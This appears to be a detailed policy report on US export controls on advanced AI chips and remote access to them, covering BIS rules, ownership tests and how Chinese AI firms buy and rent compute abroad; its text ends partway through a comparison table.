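# Disclosure of AI firms' foreign operations and remote access to restricted compute

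## Chip controls, remote access and the audiences for disclosure

US export controls on AI chips forbid anyone to send the most powerful processors to China and certain other countries without a US government license. They also restrict sales to companies based in those countries, wherever the chips are to be delivered. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, and has revised them repeatedly since issuing the first set in October 2022. Chinese companies have still kept using the chips. Some bought them through subsidiaries abroad, and others rented computing time in Southeast Asian data centers, so that only data crossed a border.

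How much anyone knows about AI firms' foreign operations and remote access to restricted compute depends on who must disclose them and to whom. Chip suppliers question their customers, companies report to the government, and publicly traded firms publish filings for investors. Most of the detail stays with the suppliers and the government.

### What the controls cover

An advanced AI chip is a processor that can do many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Many of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives two main reasons for restricting them. The US government wants to keep its lead in chips and AI, and it worries about China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which turns commercial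 technology to military use and blurs the line between civilian and military customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), explains the security concern that enough computing power can train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Opponents answer that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, though the Congressional Research Service points out that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance.

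The controls form part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods and technology with military uses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to every item of US origin, wherever it is, and to some foreign-made items that contain US parts or derive from US technology. An export, reexport or in-country transfer may require a license. Sending a server full of chips from California to Singapore is an export, and if the buyer then ships it to Malaysia, that is a reexport. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within one foreign country. The server need not move for this to happen, since its Malaysian owner could sell it to someone else in Malaysia or start using it for something else. Goods that only pass through a country count as exports to their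 final destination.

An engineer in Beijing who logs in to that server does not easily fit any of these definitions. The engineer has remote access, which means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data center without receiving the chips. BIS used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm alert that quotes this advice, describes the November 2026 rule (the Remote Access Rule) as a significant policy shift. BIS now treats a foreign data center's change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. Chips inside the United States have never been exported, so the rule does not by its terms cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from an American facility.

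### Which companies the controls restrict

The controls identify companies in two ways, one of which is by nationality. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries, and China here includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A subsidiary in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai is therefore covered, even if all its employees and servers are in Singapore.

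The other way is to name the restricted parties on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to supply them. A list of names can go out of date when a business changes hands. In November 2020 the Chinese company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium. The Congressional Research Service recounts that BIS did not list Honor, and that Honor went back to working with American suppliers. BIS later wrote the Affiliates Rule, which extended list-based restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended it in November 2025.

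### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a yardstick that works across different designs, and it uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so counting operations alone would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying the count by the bit length largely removes this difference.

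Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, a widely used GPU, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the values that are zero. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high, about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives the chip's TPP, 15,832. The 16-bit rate without sparsity, about 989.5 trillion operations per second, gives the same TPP when multiplied by 16.

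BIS adds up the individual scores for a group of chips and calls the sum aggregate TPP. The Remote Access Rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000. A lawyers' commentary, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough to exceed it. Aggregate TPP measures the hardware's peak performance, based on the manufacturer's figures, but not how many hours a customer used it or for what.

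### Three routes to the same computing power

A Chinese AI developer that wants to use a thousand H100s could have a foreign subsidiary buy them. The first chip controls, in 2022, depended largely on the destination country, which left room for such purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), part of a package that required licenses worldwide for certain dealings with companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Since then, honest sellers have had difficulty knowing who ultimately owns a buyer, because the order comes from a real company with a real address and the parent may be several layers of ownership above it.

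Renting was simpler, and until November 2026 it appeared to be lawful. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rules restricted sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but the same companies could rent those chips in other countries. BIS now takes the position that an older control already covered some of these rentals, which National Law Review says may surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review attributes this to data centers that served customers in China, and adds that some of the hardware was probably smuggled onward. Import statistics do not show how much was smuggled.

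The remaining route is smuggling, or diversion, in which the hardware itself goes to a place or buyer that the rules forbid, usually under false papers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. The defendants' network allegedly put invented brand names on the chips and declared them as "adapters", according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

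Different records expose subsidiary purchases, rentals and diversion. When a subsidiary buys chips, the invoice may be accurate, but it omits the parent's name, which company registers may or may not supply. When a developer rents compute, customs papers name the data center but not the tenant, so the evidence is in the operator's contracts and access logs. Diversion is harder to expose because the papers are false, and asking for more may only produce more false ones. Morrison Foerster lists BIS inspections of buyers, cargo detentions at ports and whistleblowers among the ways investigations start.

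### Who learns of a deal

The chip supplier is usually the first to receive a disclosure. Sellers have long had to watch for red flags, which are warning signs they must resolve before going ahead with a sale. Under the Remote Access Rule, they also have to consider their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects a chip seller to obtain and keep records of the checks a foreign data center makes on its own customers, including whether anyone from a covered country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, that is itself a red flag. The seller gets this information from a business that wants the chips, and BIS can ask the seller for the records.

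Companies also file documents directly with the government. Under the regulations as they stood in August 2026, a company applying for a license to export AI chips had to attach a purchase order and state the total TPP of the items, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can compare with later shipments. The Remote Access Rule adds monthly reports on certain chips going to American-owned recipients in five countries. A company can also submit a voluntary self-disclosure, telling BIS that it may have broken the rules in the hope of a smaller penalty. All of these filings depend on a company to start them, so a seller that does not know it is dealing with a covered company, or prefers not to know, files nothing. BIS can investigate using subpoenas and inspections, but it first needs some reason to do so.

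Investors read the regular reports and event announcements that an issuer, a company whose shares or bonds are on offer to the public, must publish. Much of what these must include depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider it important, which is a different test from whether a sale endangers national security. A private company that has issued no securities to the public may have nothing to file. Still, investor filings sometimes contain export-control news that no government notice does. The Congressional Research Service cites the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, for the companies that BIS put on the Entity List in 2025. But it cites Nvidia's April 2025 Form 8-K, the form listed companies use to announce significant events, for the requirement that Nvidia get a license to sell its H20 chip in China.

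Very little of what suppliers and the government learn reaches the public record. Suppliers have no general duty to publish their customer checks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, keeps license applications and related information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them would serve the national interest. Companies that comment on the Remote Access Rule may also mark parts of their comments as business confidential and provide an edited version for the public. Congress sees more than the public does because a recent law requires BIS to report to it every year on licensing and inspections. BIS has not issued its annual public reports on trade with China since 2022. Some figures become public through Congress. The Congressional Research Service, citing a House committee's press release, says that BIS reportedly licensed more than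 $100 billion in exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both on the Entity List, between November 2020 and April 2021.

Prosecutions also make records public, but they do so late. The American software company Cadence sold chip-design tools to a listed Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021, and did not plead guilty until July 2025.

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

Entries up to September 2025 draw mainly on the chronology by the Congressional Research Service.

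- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100.
- January 2023: BIS extends the restrictions to Macau.
- October 2023: BIS controls more chips and adds license requirements that follow a company's headquarters or ultimate parent.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have limited Chinese access to cloud computing.
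- May 2025: BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
- November 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends the Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026, unless it extends the suspension.
- January 12, 2026: the House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, which would put remote access expressly under export-control law, by 369 votes to 22. It had not become law by mid-November.
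- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China.
- September 29, 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".
- November 19, 2026: the Remote Access Rule takes effect, four days after BIS announces it.

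Under the September 2026 order, US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for all artificial intelligence, however modest. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and does not require agencies to alter older documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, therefore refers to ordinary AI chips and servers, the same kind of goods that earlier BIS regulations call "Artificial Intelligence commodities". Anyone searching US government records on the subject now has to try both terms.

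## How AI developers buy and rent chips abroad

A developer that uses AI chips in another country may not own them, and its name may not be on the contract. One company can own the building and its power supply and another the servers, while the engineers who log in work for a third company in Beijing. Renting is normal in the industry, and Anthropic and OpenAI also rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. For Chinese developers, though, how the law applies may depend on which company signs the contract and which one owns the servers, and the available evidence depends on which company keeps the records.

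### A subsidiary that owns the servers

In the simplest arrangement, a single corporate group owns, runs and uses the chips. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia buys servers from a manufacturer or distributor with the group's money or a loan, and installs them in its own data center or in rented space. The parent's staff then log in from China. The seller keeps the purchase order and invoice, Malaysian customs has the import declaration, and BIS gets an application if the seller asks for a license. Records of who uses the servers can stay within the group because no outside operator runs them.

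Chinese internet companies have spent the past two years building data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, applied for licenses for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action, which is neither an approval nor a denial. The applications became public only because the House Foreign Affairs Committee invoked the national interest to release licensing records in November 2026, as Goel explains in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

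White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in January 2026 that Chinese companies would not be able to use Nvidia H200 chips to build data centers overseas and compete with American cloud companies, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

People disagree about whether subsidiaries could lawfully buy such chips without a license between May 2025 and May 2026. The think tank FDD (2026) says the Commerce Department acknowledged that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a license for over a year. But when BIS issued guidance in May 2026, a spokesperson said the license requirements had "been in place since 2023". *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) adds that, according to Nvidia, the department had already stated the requirement in a letter to the company.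 Nvidia therefore had notice before the guidance, though server makers and distributors may not have.

### A direct lease of a whole cluster

In a direct lease, an operator owns the servers and the developer rents all of them, or a large block, often for several years. The operator may sign the tenant first and borrow against the contract to buy the hardware. Once the servers are running, the developer pays rent and its engineers log in from wherever they work. A lease leaves records with more outside parties than a purchase by the developer's subsidiary does. The operator has the lease and the access logs, the chip supplier has the order and any inquiries it made about the tenant, and lenders have copies of the contracts that secure their loans.

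ByteDance's lease in Norway is an example. In April 2025 the London-based startup Nscale was trying to raise about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance, according to an investor document described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025). Nscale expected the contract to be worth $2 billion and offered lenders its chips, data center leases and customer contracts as security, as GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play* reports. ByteDance confirmed the talks but indicated the figure might be too high.

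The eventual customer was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which signed for more than 2,000 B200 chips. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring supplied 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue. Nscale took in roughly $33 million that year, according to The Next Web (2026), so Spring's share was about $24 million, which may cover only part of a longer contract. The private document of 2025 named ByteDance, but Nscale's filings for its US share offering did not mention the company, and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer.

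Most of what the public knows about ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia comes from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 systems containing some 36,000 B200 chips. Reuters, citing the report, said the project would likely cost more than $2.5 billion and that Aolani's existing hardware was worth about $100 million. Aolani would own and operate the servers, which the American company Aivres would supply. The first payments had reportedly been made, but Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, said it was unclear who was funding the project.

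Who pays for the servers matters because a tenant that pays in advance can have much of an owner's influence over them. The Decoder reports that Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and that Aolani has said publicly that its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them. In November 2026 bankers were reconsidering whether to finance Aolani's purchase, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Aolani said it was working to remain compliant. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that lenders elsewhere in Asia now want export-control clauses in their loan agreements, and that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders.

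*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted by The Irish Times, cites two people with direct knowledge who said in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. Other people familiar with the practice said Chinese companies typically leased these data centers from non-Chinese owners. The report does not name Alibaba's landlords or give the size of its clusters, and neither company responded to questions. Chinese restrictions on exporting private data limit the practice, since a model that needs a local client's data has to finish its training in China. Alibaba has since confirmed the expansion, though not any particular lease, by saying on the record that the Remote Access Rule could affect some of its data center plans abroad (Hürriyet Daily News, *Chinese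 tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*).

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is a smaller company with less money to build its own data centers. The White House said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a facility in Thailand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". Moonshot's own denial, relayed by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, concerned a separate accusation that it had trained a model on the outputs of American ones. CNBC later reported that Moonshot was in talks about European clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs, with no contract reported. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted the clusters for inference (running a finished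 model for users) but also asked about training.

Most of these leases appeared lawful when the companies made them. The sources in The Irish Times described the practice as compliant, and Nvidia said the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" such as China. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that data centers there could make their own commercial decisions as long as they did not circumvent export controls. BIS could have restricted overseas cloud services by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the agency had not used this power. BIS has since reinterpreted an older control, which puts the legality of some of these leases in doubt. Moonshot could apparently have rented chips at the Thai facility lawfully, but would have needed a license to buy them.

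ByteDance's cluster of 2,000 B200s in Norway has an aggregate TPP of 72 million (36,000 per chip), six times the new threshold. Its planned cluster in Malaysia would have more than 100 times the threshold.

Nvidia has also told cloud partners worldwide that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Existing leases could continue. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the limit, and its sales staff reportedly passed it on by word of mouth, so there may be no written policy for an investigator to request.

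### A lease through an intermediary

Sometimes the developer deals with an intermediary instead of the operator. The intermediary may rent a cluster and sublet it, or buy servers and place them in someone else's building. The developer pays the intermediary, which pays the operator or landlord. The operator's contract then names the intermediary, and the agreement with the developer may exist only in the intermediary's and developer's files. An operator could check its customer thoroughly and still not learn whose engineers were logging in, unless it asked whom that customer served.

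Landlords can be even further removed from the computing. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company now under US criminal investigation, once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres. A contract for megawatts specifies how much power the tenant can draw and need not list any chips.

Before November 2026, a foreign intermediary that truly owned its chips and rented out computing time had much the same legal position as any other operator, unless it was secretly a Chinese company's subsidiary or had lied to get the chips. The Remote Access Rule also applies to intermediaries that knowingly serve covered companies. Even so, industry insiders say Chinese developers are looking at data centers in the United States and Europe, using local entities with no obvious ties to China. In Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry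 hard*, Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research mentions Japan and Kazakhstan as places where middlemen might lease capacity. The insiders consider such arrangements risky and doubt that developers will easily find clusters large enough to train new models.

### Ordinary cloud rental by the hour

To rent chips from a cloud provider, a developer or one of its employees opens an account, chooses a type of machine and pays for the hours used. The provider bought the chips earlier and shares them among many customers, so its purchase records do not name the developer, but it does hold the registration details, bills and usage logs. Tom's Hardware points out that customers who rent this way do not own the hardware. They also have no servers reserved for them, which makes the arrangement less suitable for a training run that needs thousands of linked chips for weeks.

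*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers worldwide could rent computing power equal to about 9 million H100s. It starts from chips sold between 2022 and 2025, equal to about 20 million H100s, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies without cloud services, and the computing power set aside for leading American AI developers. Chinese customers use an unknown share of what remains. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably do rent inside the United States, but prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. Renting small amounts abroad appeared lawful before November 2026, and the new rule does not affect such rentals.

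### How much computing power is involved

Reuters reported that overseas subsidiaries bought "hundreds of thousands" of chips between May 2025 and May 2026, citing a person in the chip supply chain. No published method supports this number. TrendForce's *U.S. Moves to Block AI Chip Exports to Overseas Chinese Units* (2026) attributes the figure to "sources" in the plural, but the article summarizes the same Reuters report, so it is not independent confirmation.

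Estimates of rented computing power are based on more evidence. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. They then add up China's domestic production, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* did this in April 2026, and ChinaTalk revised its model in November. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published its own estimates in October. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports them, citing the South China Morning Post.

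| Estimate | Remote access (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Remote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 1 million (implied) | 2.8 million (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million) | over a third |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026, via ServerNews | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million (implied) | about a fifth |
| Institute for Progress forecast for the end of 2027, via ServerNews | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

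The three estimates for 2026 put remote access at roughly a million H100-equivalents, but they differ much more on China's total. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.2 million counts only rented chips in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the chips in those clusters are rented, and calls its numbers illustrative.

All of these estimates of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad depend on guesses about tenants. Epoch AI tracks the capacity of large data centers. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch's data, sites in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three Johor sites hold roughly 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and earns 69 percent of its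 revenue from an unnamed customer that owns a "leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. If analysts have misidentified one tenant of that size, their estimates could be far off. Epoch's separate database of chip owners cannot serve as a check, because its totals for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

Chinese use is even harder to estimate from import figures. National Law Review ranks Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top ten importers but gives no quantities. For Malaysia, analysts have used export statistics from Taiwan, where many AI servers come from. Tom's Hardware reported a 366 percent rise in shipments in early 2025, but the categories cover computer systems and components in general, and buyers may have been stockpiling before an expected US rule.

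Hardware imported into a country can also be shipped out again. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Those chips would count as Malaysian imports even though no one in Malaysia was renting them out.

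### American developers' sites abroad

American developers use foreign data centers too, though most of their capacity is at home. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of data center construction (2026). Electricity shortages and slow permits could push more clusters overseas, a prospect that Brookings describes as increasingly political. Bloomberg Government's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reports that Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a data center in Norway in July 2025, with OpenAI as its main customer. ByteDance's subsidiary has also dealt with Nscale in Norway.

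The Remote Access Rule requires a license to ship any advanced AI chips to five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A supplier can ship there without that license if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. This reporting system does not cover Norway or the Gulf states. Chip exports to Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates already need a license, so any reporting duties there come from the terms of each license or from agreements between governments. Outsiders generally learn of those terms when a government or one of the companies publishes them.

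## Tracing a customer to its parent company

Sellers of AI chips need to know who owns their customers. BIS has written two ownership tests that are easy to confuse. The headquarters test applies to advanced chips and servers containing them, and depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended, applies to a much wider range of goods and depends on how much of the customer belongs to parties on US restricted lists.

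### The headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the headquarters test in October 2023, and it took effect on November 17. The agency wanted to keep Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and continuing to train AI models there (BIS, 2023). Sellers now needed a license, even for otherwise unrestricted countries, if they knew the chips were going to a company the test covered. Under the EAR, a seller who is aware that a fact is highly probable also counts as knowing it.

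Chinese internet groups often have a Cayman Islands holding company as their ultimate parent, so a test based on place of incorporation would miss them. Alibaba's parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou, so the headquarters test applies to its subsidiaries everywhere.

Other companies' headquarters are harder to identify. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out that the 2023 rule defined neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company". A business might have its registered office in the Cayman Islands, its directors in Singapore and most of its engineers in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how to define a headquartered company, and whether sellers could get the information needed to apply a definition. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls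 on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"*, published in December 2023, still used both terms without defining them.

BIS expected sellers to evaluate the information that reached them in the normal course of business, but did not ask them to investigate every buyer. It stated this expectation in its reply to companies' comments on the section of the EAR that contained the test. It encouraged sellers to collect signed statements from end users, but did not expect one from every computer user in China.

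The 2023 rules required some new disclosures. For certain advanced chips, a seller could avoid a full license application by notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for a decision. The notice had to identify the purchaser, the recipients and a single end user, along with the quantity, value and expected use. The FAQs did not list the parent company among the required details, so BIS might have to trace it from the other names. Exporters also had to put the control classification of advanced chips on their invoices. A reseller in Malaysia could then see that the goods were restricted, but would still have to find out who owned the next buyer.

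### The guidance of May 2026

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to another section of the EAR, as part of a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The older headquarters test was now in the same paragraph as the worldwide requirement, so sellers were unsure whether BIS would still enforce the test.

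BIS had promised both a regulation to formalize the change and a replacement rule. Two lawyers, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), report in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that no replacement had appeared by early June 2026. They also describe a May 12, 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so its decision mostly added to the confusion.

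The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied on May 31 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that the November 2023 requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. The non-enforcement policy covered only customers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in the restricted countries. The guidance restated the requirement without mentioning knowledge, so a seller that never asked about a customer's parent may have trouble pleading ignorance. On June 17, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered products containing the chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, wherever those customers operate.

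The guidance did not settle the status of chips already in data centers. BIS wrote that "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips "until further notice". It did not define a bona fide operator, as Rosenbaum and Levitt note. The term would presumably cover an independent Malaysian company that had bought servers in good faith. It is less clear whether it covers a Chinese developer's own subsidiary, which may also run a real data center. BIS did not declare the original purchases lawful, and it referred companies to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure.

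Another gap concerned chips that a subsidiary orders directly from a factory. A separate rule requires TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make extra checks on customers for AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*, said BIS had not clarified whether it was enforcing that rule.

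### The Affiliates Rule

Entity List restrictions used to cover a listed company's branches in the same country, even those that traded under another name, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them too. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025) explains that listed parties could set up new foreign companies to get around the restrictions. BIS then had to find each new company and publish another rule to list it.

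The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, individually or together. The rule covers owners that are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or are under certain Treasury sanctions. It does not cover companies in the United States, even those wholly owned by a listed party.

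Suppose that two companies on the Entity List each own part of a third company, and no other listed party has a stake:

- 30% + 20% = 50%: the third company is restricted.
- 30% + 19% = 49%: the third company is not automatically restricted.

The 50 percent ownership rule does not cover a customer if owners on a restricted-party list hold only 49 percent of it. The seller still has to investigate further, because BIS treats a significant minority stake held by a listed party as a red flag.

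Once listed parties' combined ownership of a company reaches the threshold, BIS counts that company's entire stake in any other company as if a listed party held it. In an example from BIS, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and listed Company B owns 15 percent, so C is restricted. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too, even though multiplying the percentages along the chain would give A and B only a quarter of D. A seller therefore has to check each company in the chain separately, and any of them may have other listed shareholders.

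If the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. Company A in the example needs a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes it will deny the application. Company B needs licenses for fewer items and gets a case-by-case review. Company C faces the same restrictions as A, and would even if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35 percent.

The test measures only ownership, so a listed party could hold 40 percent of a company and choose most of its directors without triggering the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that BIS considers shared board members and similar ties a red flag. The agency can also add a company below the 50 percent threshold to the Entity List by name, and it invited comments on whether the threshold was too high. A branch has no separate owner, so under the Affiliates Rule a listed Chinese company's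 sales office in Malaysia would face the same restrictions as the company itself.

BIS created Red Flag 29 for sellers who know that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much. The seller must determine the percentage, get a license or find an exception that applies. A license application must name the listed owners, describe how the seller tried to establish the percentage, and explain why that failed. If BIS finds that the listed owners together hold less than half, it returns the application with a note that no license is necessary. ArentFox Schiff asked what would happen if BIS could not determine the percentage either.

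The Affiliates Rule requires sellers to determine who owns the other parties to a sale, whereas in 2023 BIS expected them only to evaluate what they learned in the ordinary course of business. BIS can hold sellers strictly liable, meaning it does not have to prove they were at fault.

BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury Department, whose Office of Foreign Assets Control runs US financial sanctions and has long applied a 50 percent rule. Both agencies count indirect stakes and add up those of different owners. Treasury freezes a sanctioned company's property and bars Americans from almost all dealings with it, while BIS requires a license for goods, software and technology covered by the EAR. The agencies also use different lists, so a customer with no sanctioned owners can pass Treasury's test and still be half owned by companies on the Entity List.

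### The suspension and the trade truce

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect. The suspension followed a meeting in South Korea between President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. In return, China suspended the restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets that it had announced on October 9, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. BIS's suspension covers listed parties of every nationality, not only Chinese ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*.

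The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until January 10, 2027, and BIS later extended the suspension to the same date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS gave no substantive reason and did not consider the public comments it had received on the rule. The restrictions will return in January unless BIS acts again. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool, which makes its future hard to predict. It also cites a former BIS official who said major companies were already updating their contracts.

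Lawyers disagree on how much of the rule applies in the meantime. Crowell & Moring says sellers still have the duty under Red Flag 29. That is hard to reconcile with Baker McKenzie's account, because it says BIS suspended every amendment the Affiliates Rule had made, including the one that created the red flag. National Law Review treats January 10 as the deadline for having procedures for unclear ownership ready.

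### One subsidiary under both tests

For example, an AI developer headquartered in Shanghai might wholly own a Singapore company, with neither company on a restricted list. The headquarters test covers the subsidiary because its ultimate parent is in China, but the Affiliates Rule would not, because no listed party owns any of it. The table compares this subsidiary with three other customers, and its last column assumes that the Affiliates Rule is in force.

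| Customer | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Shanghai developer | Covered | Not covered |
| The same subsidiary after BIS puts its parent on the Entity List | Covered | Covered |
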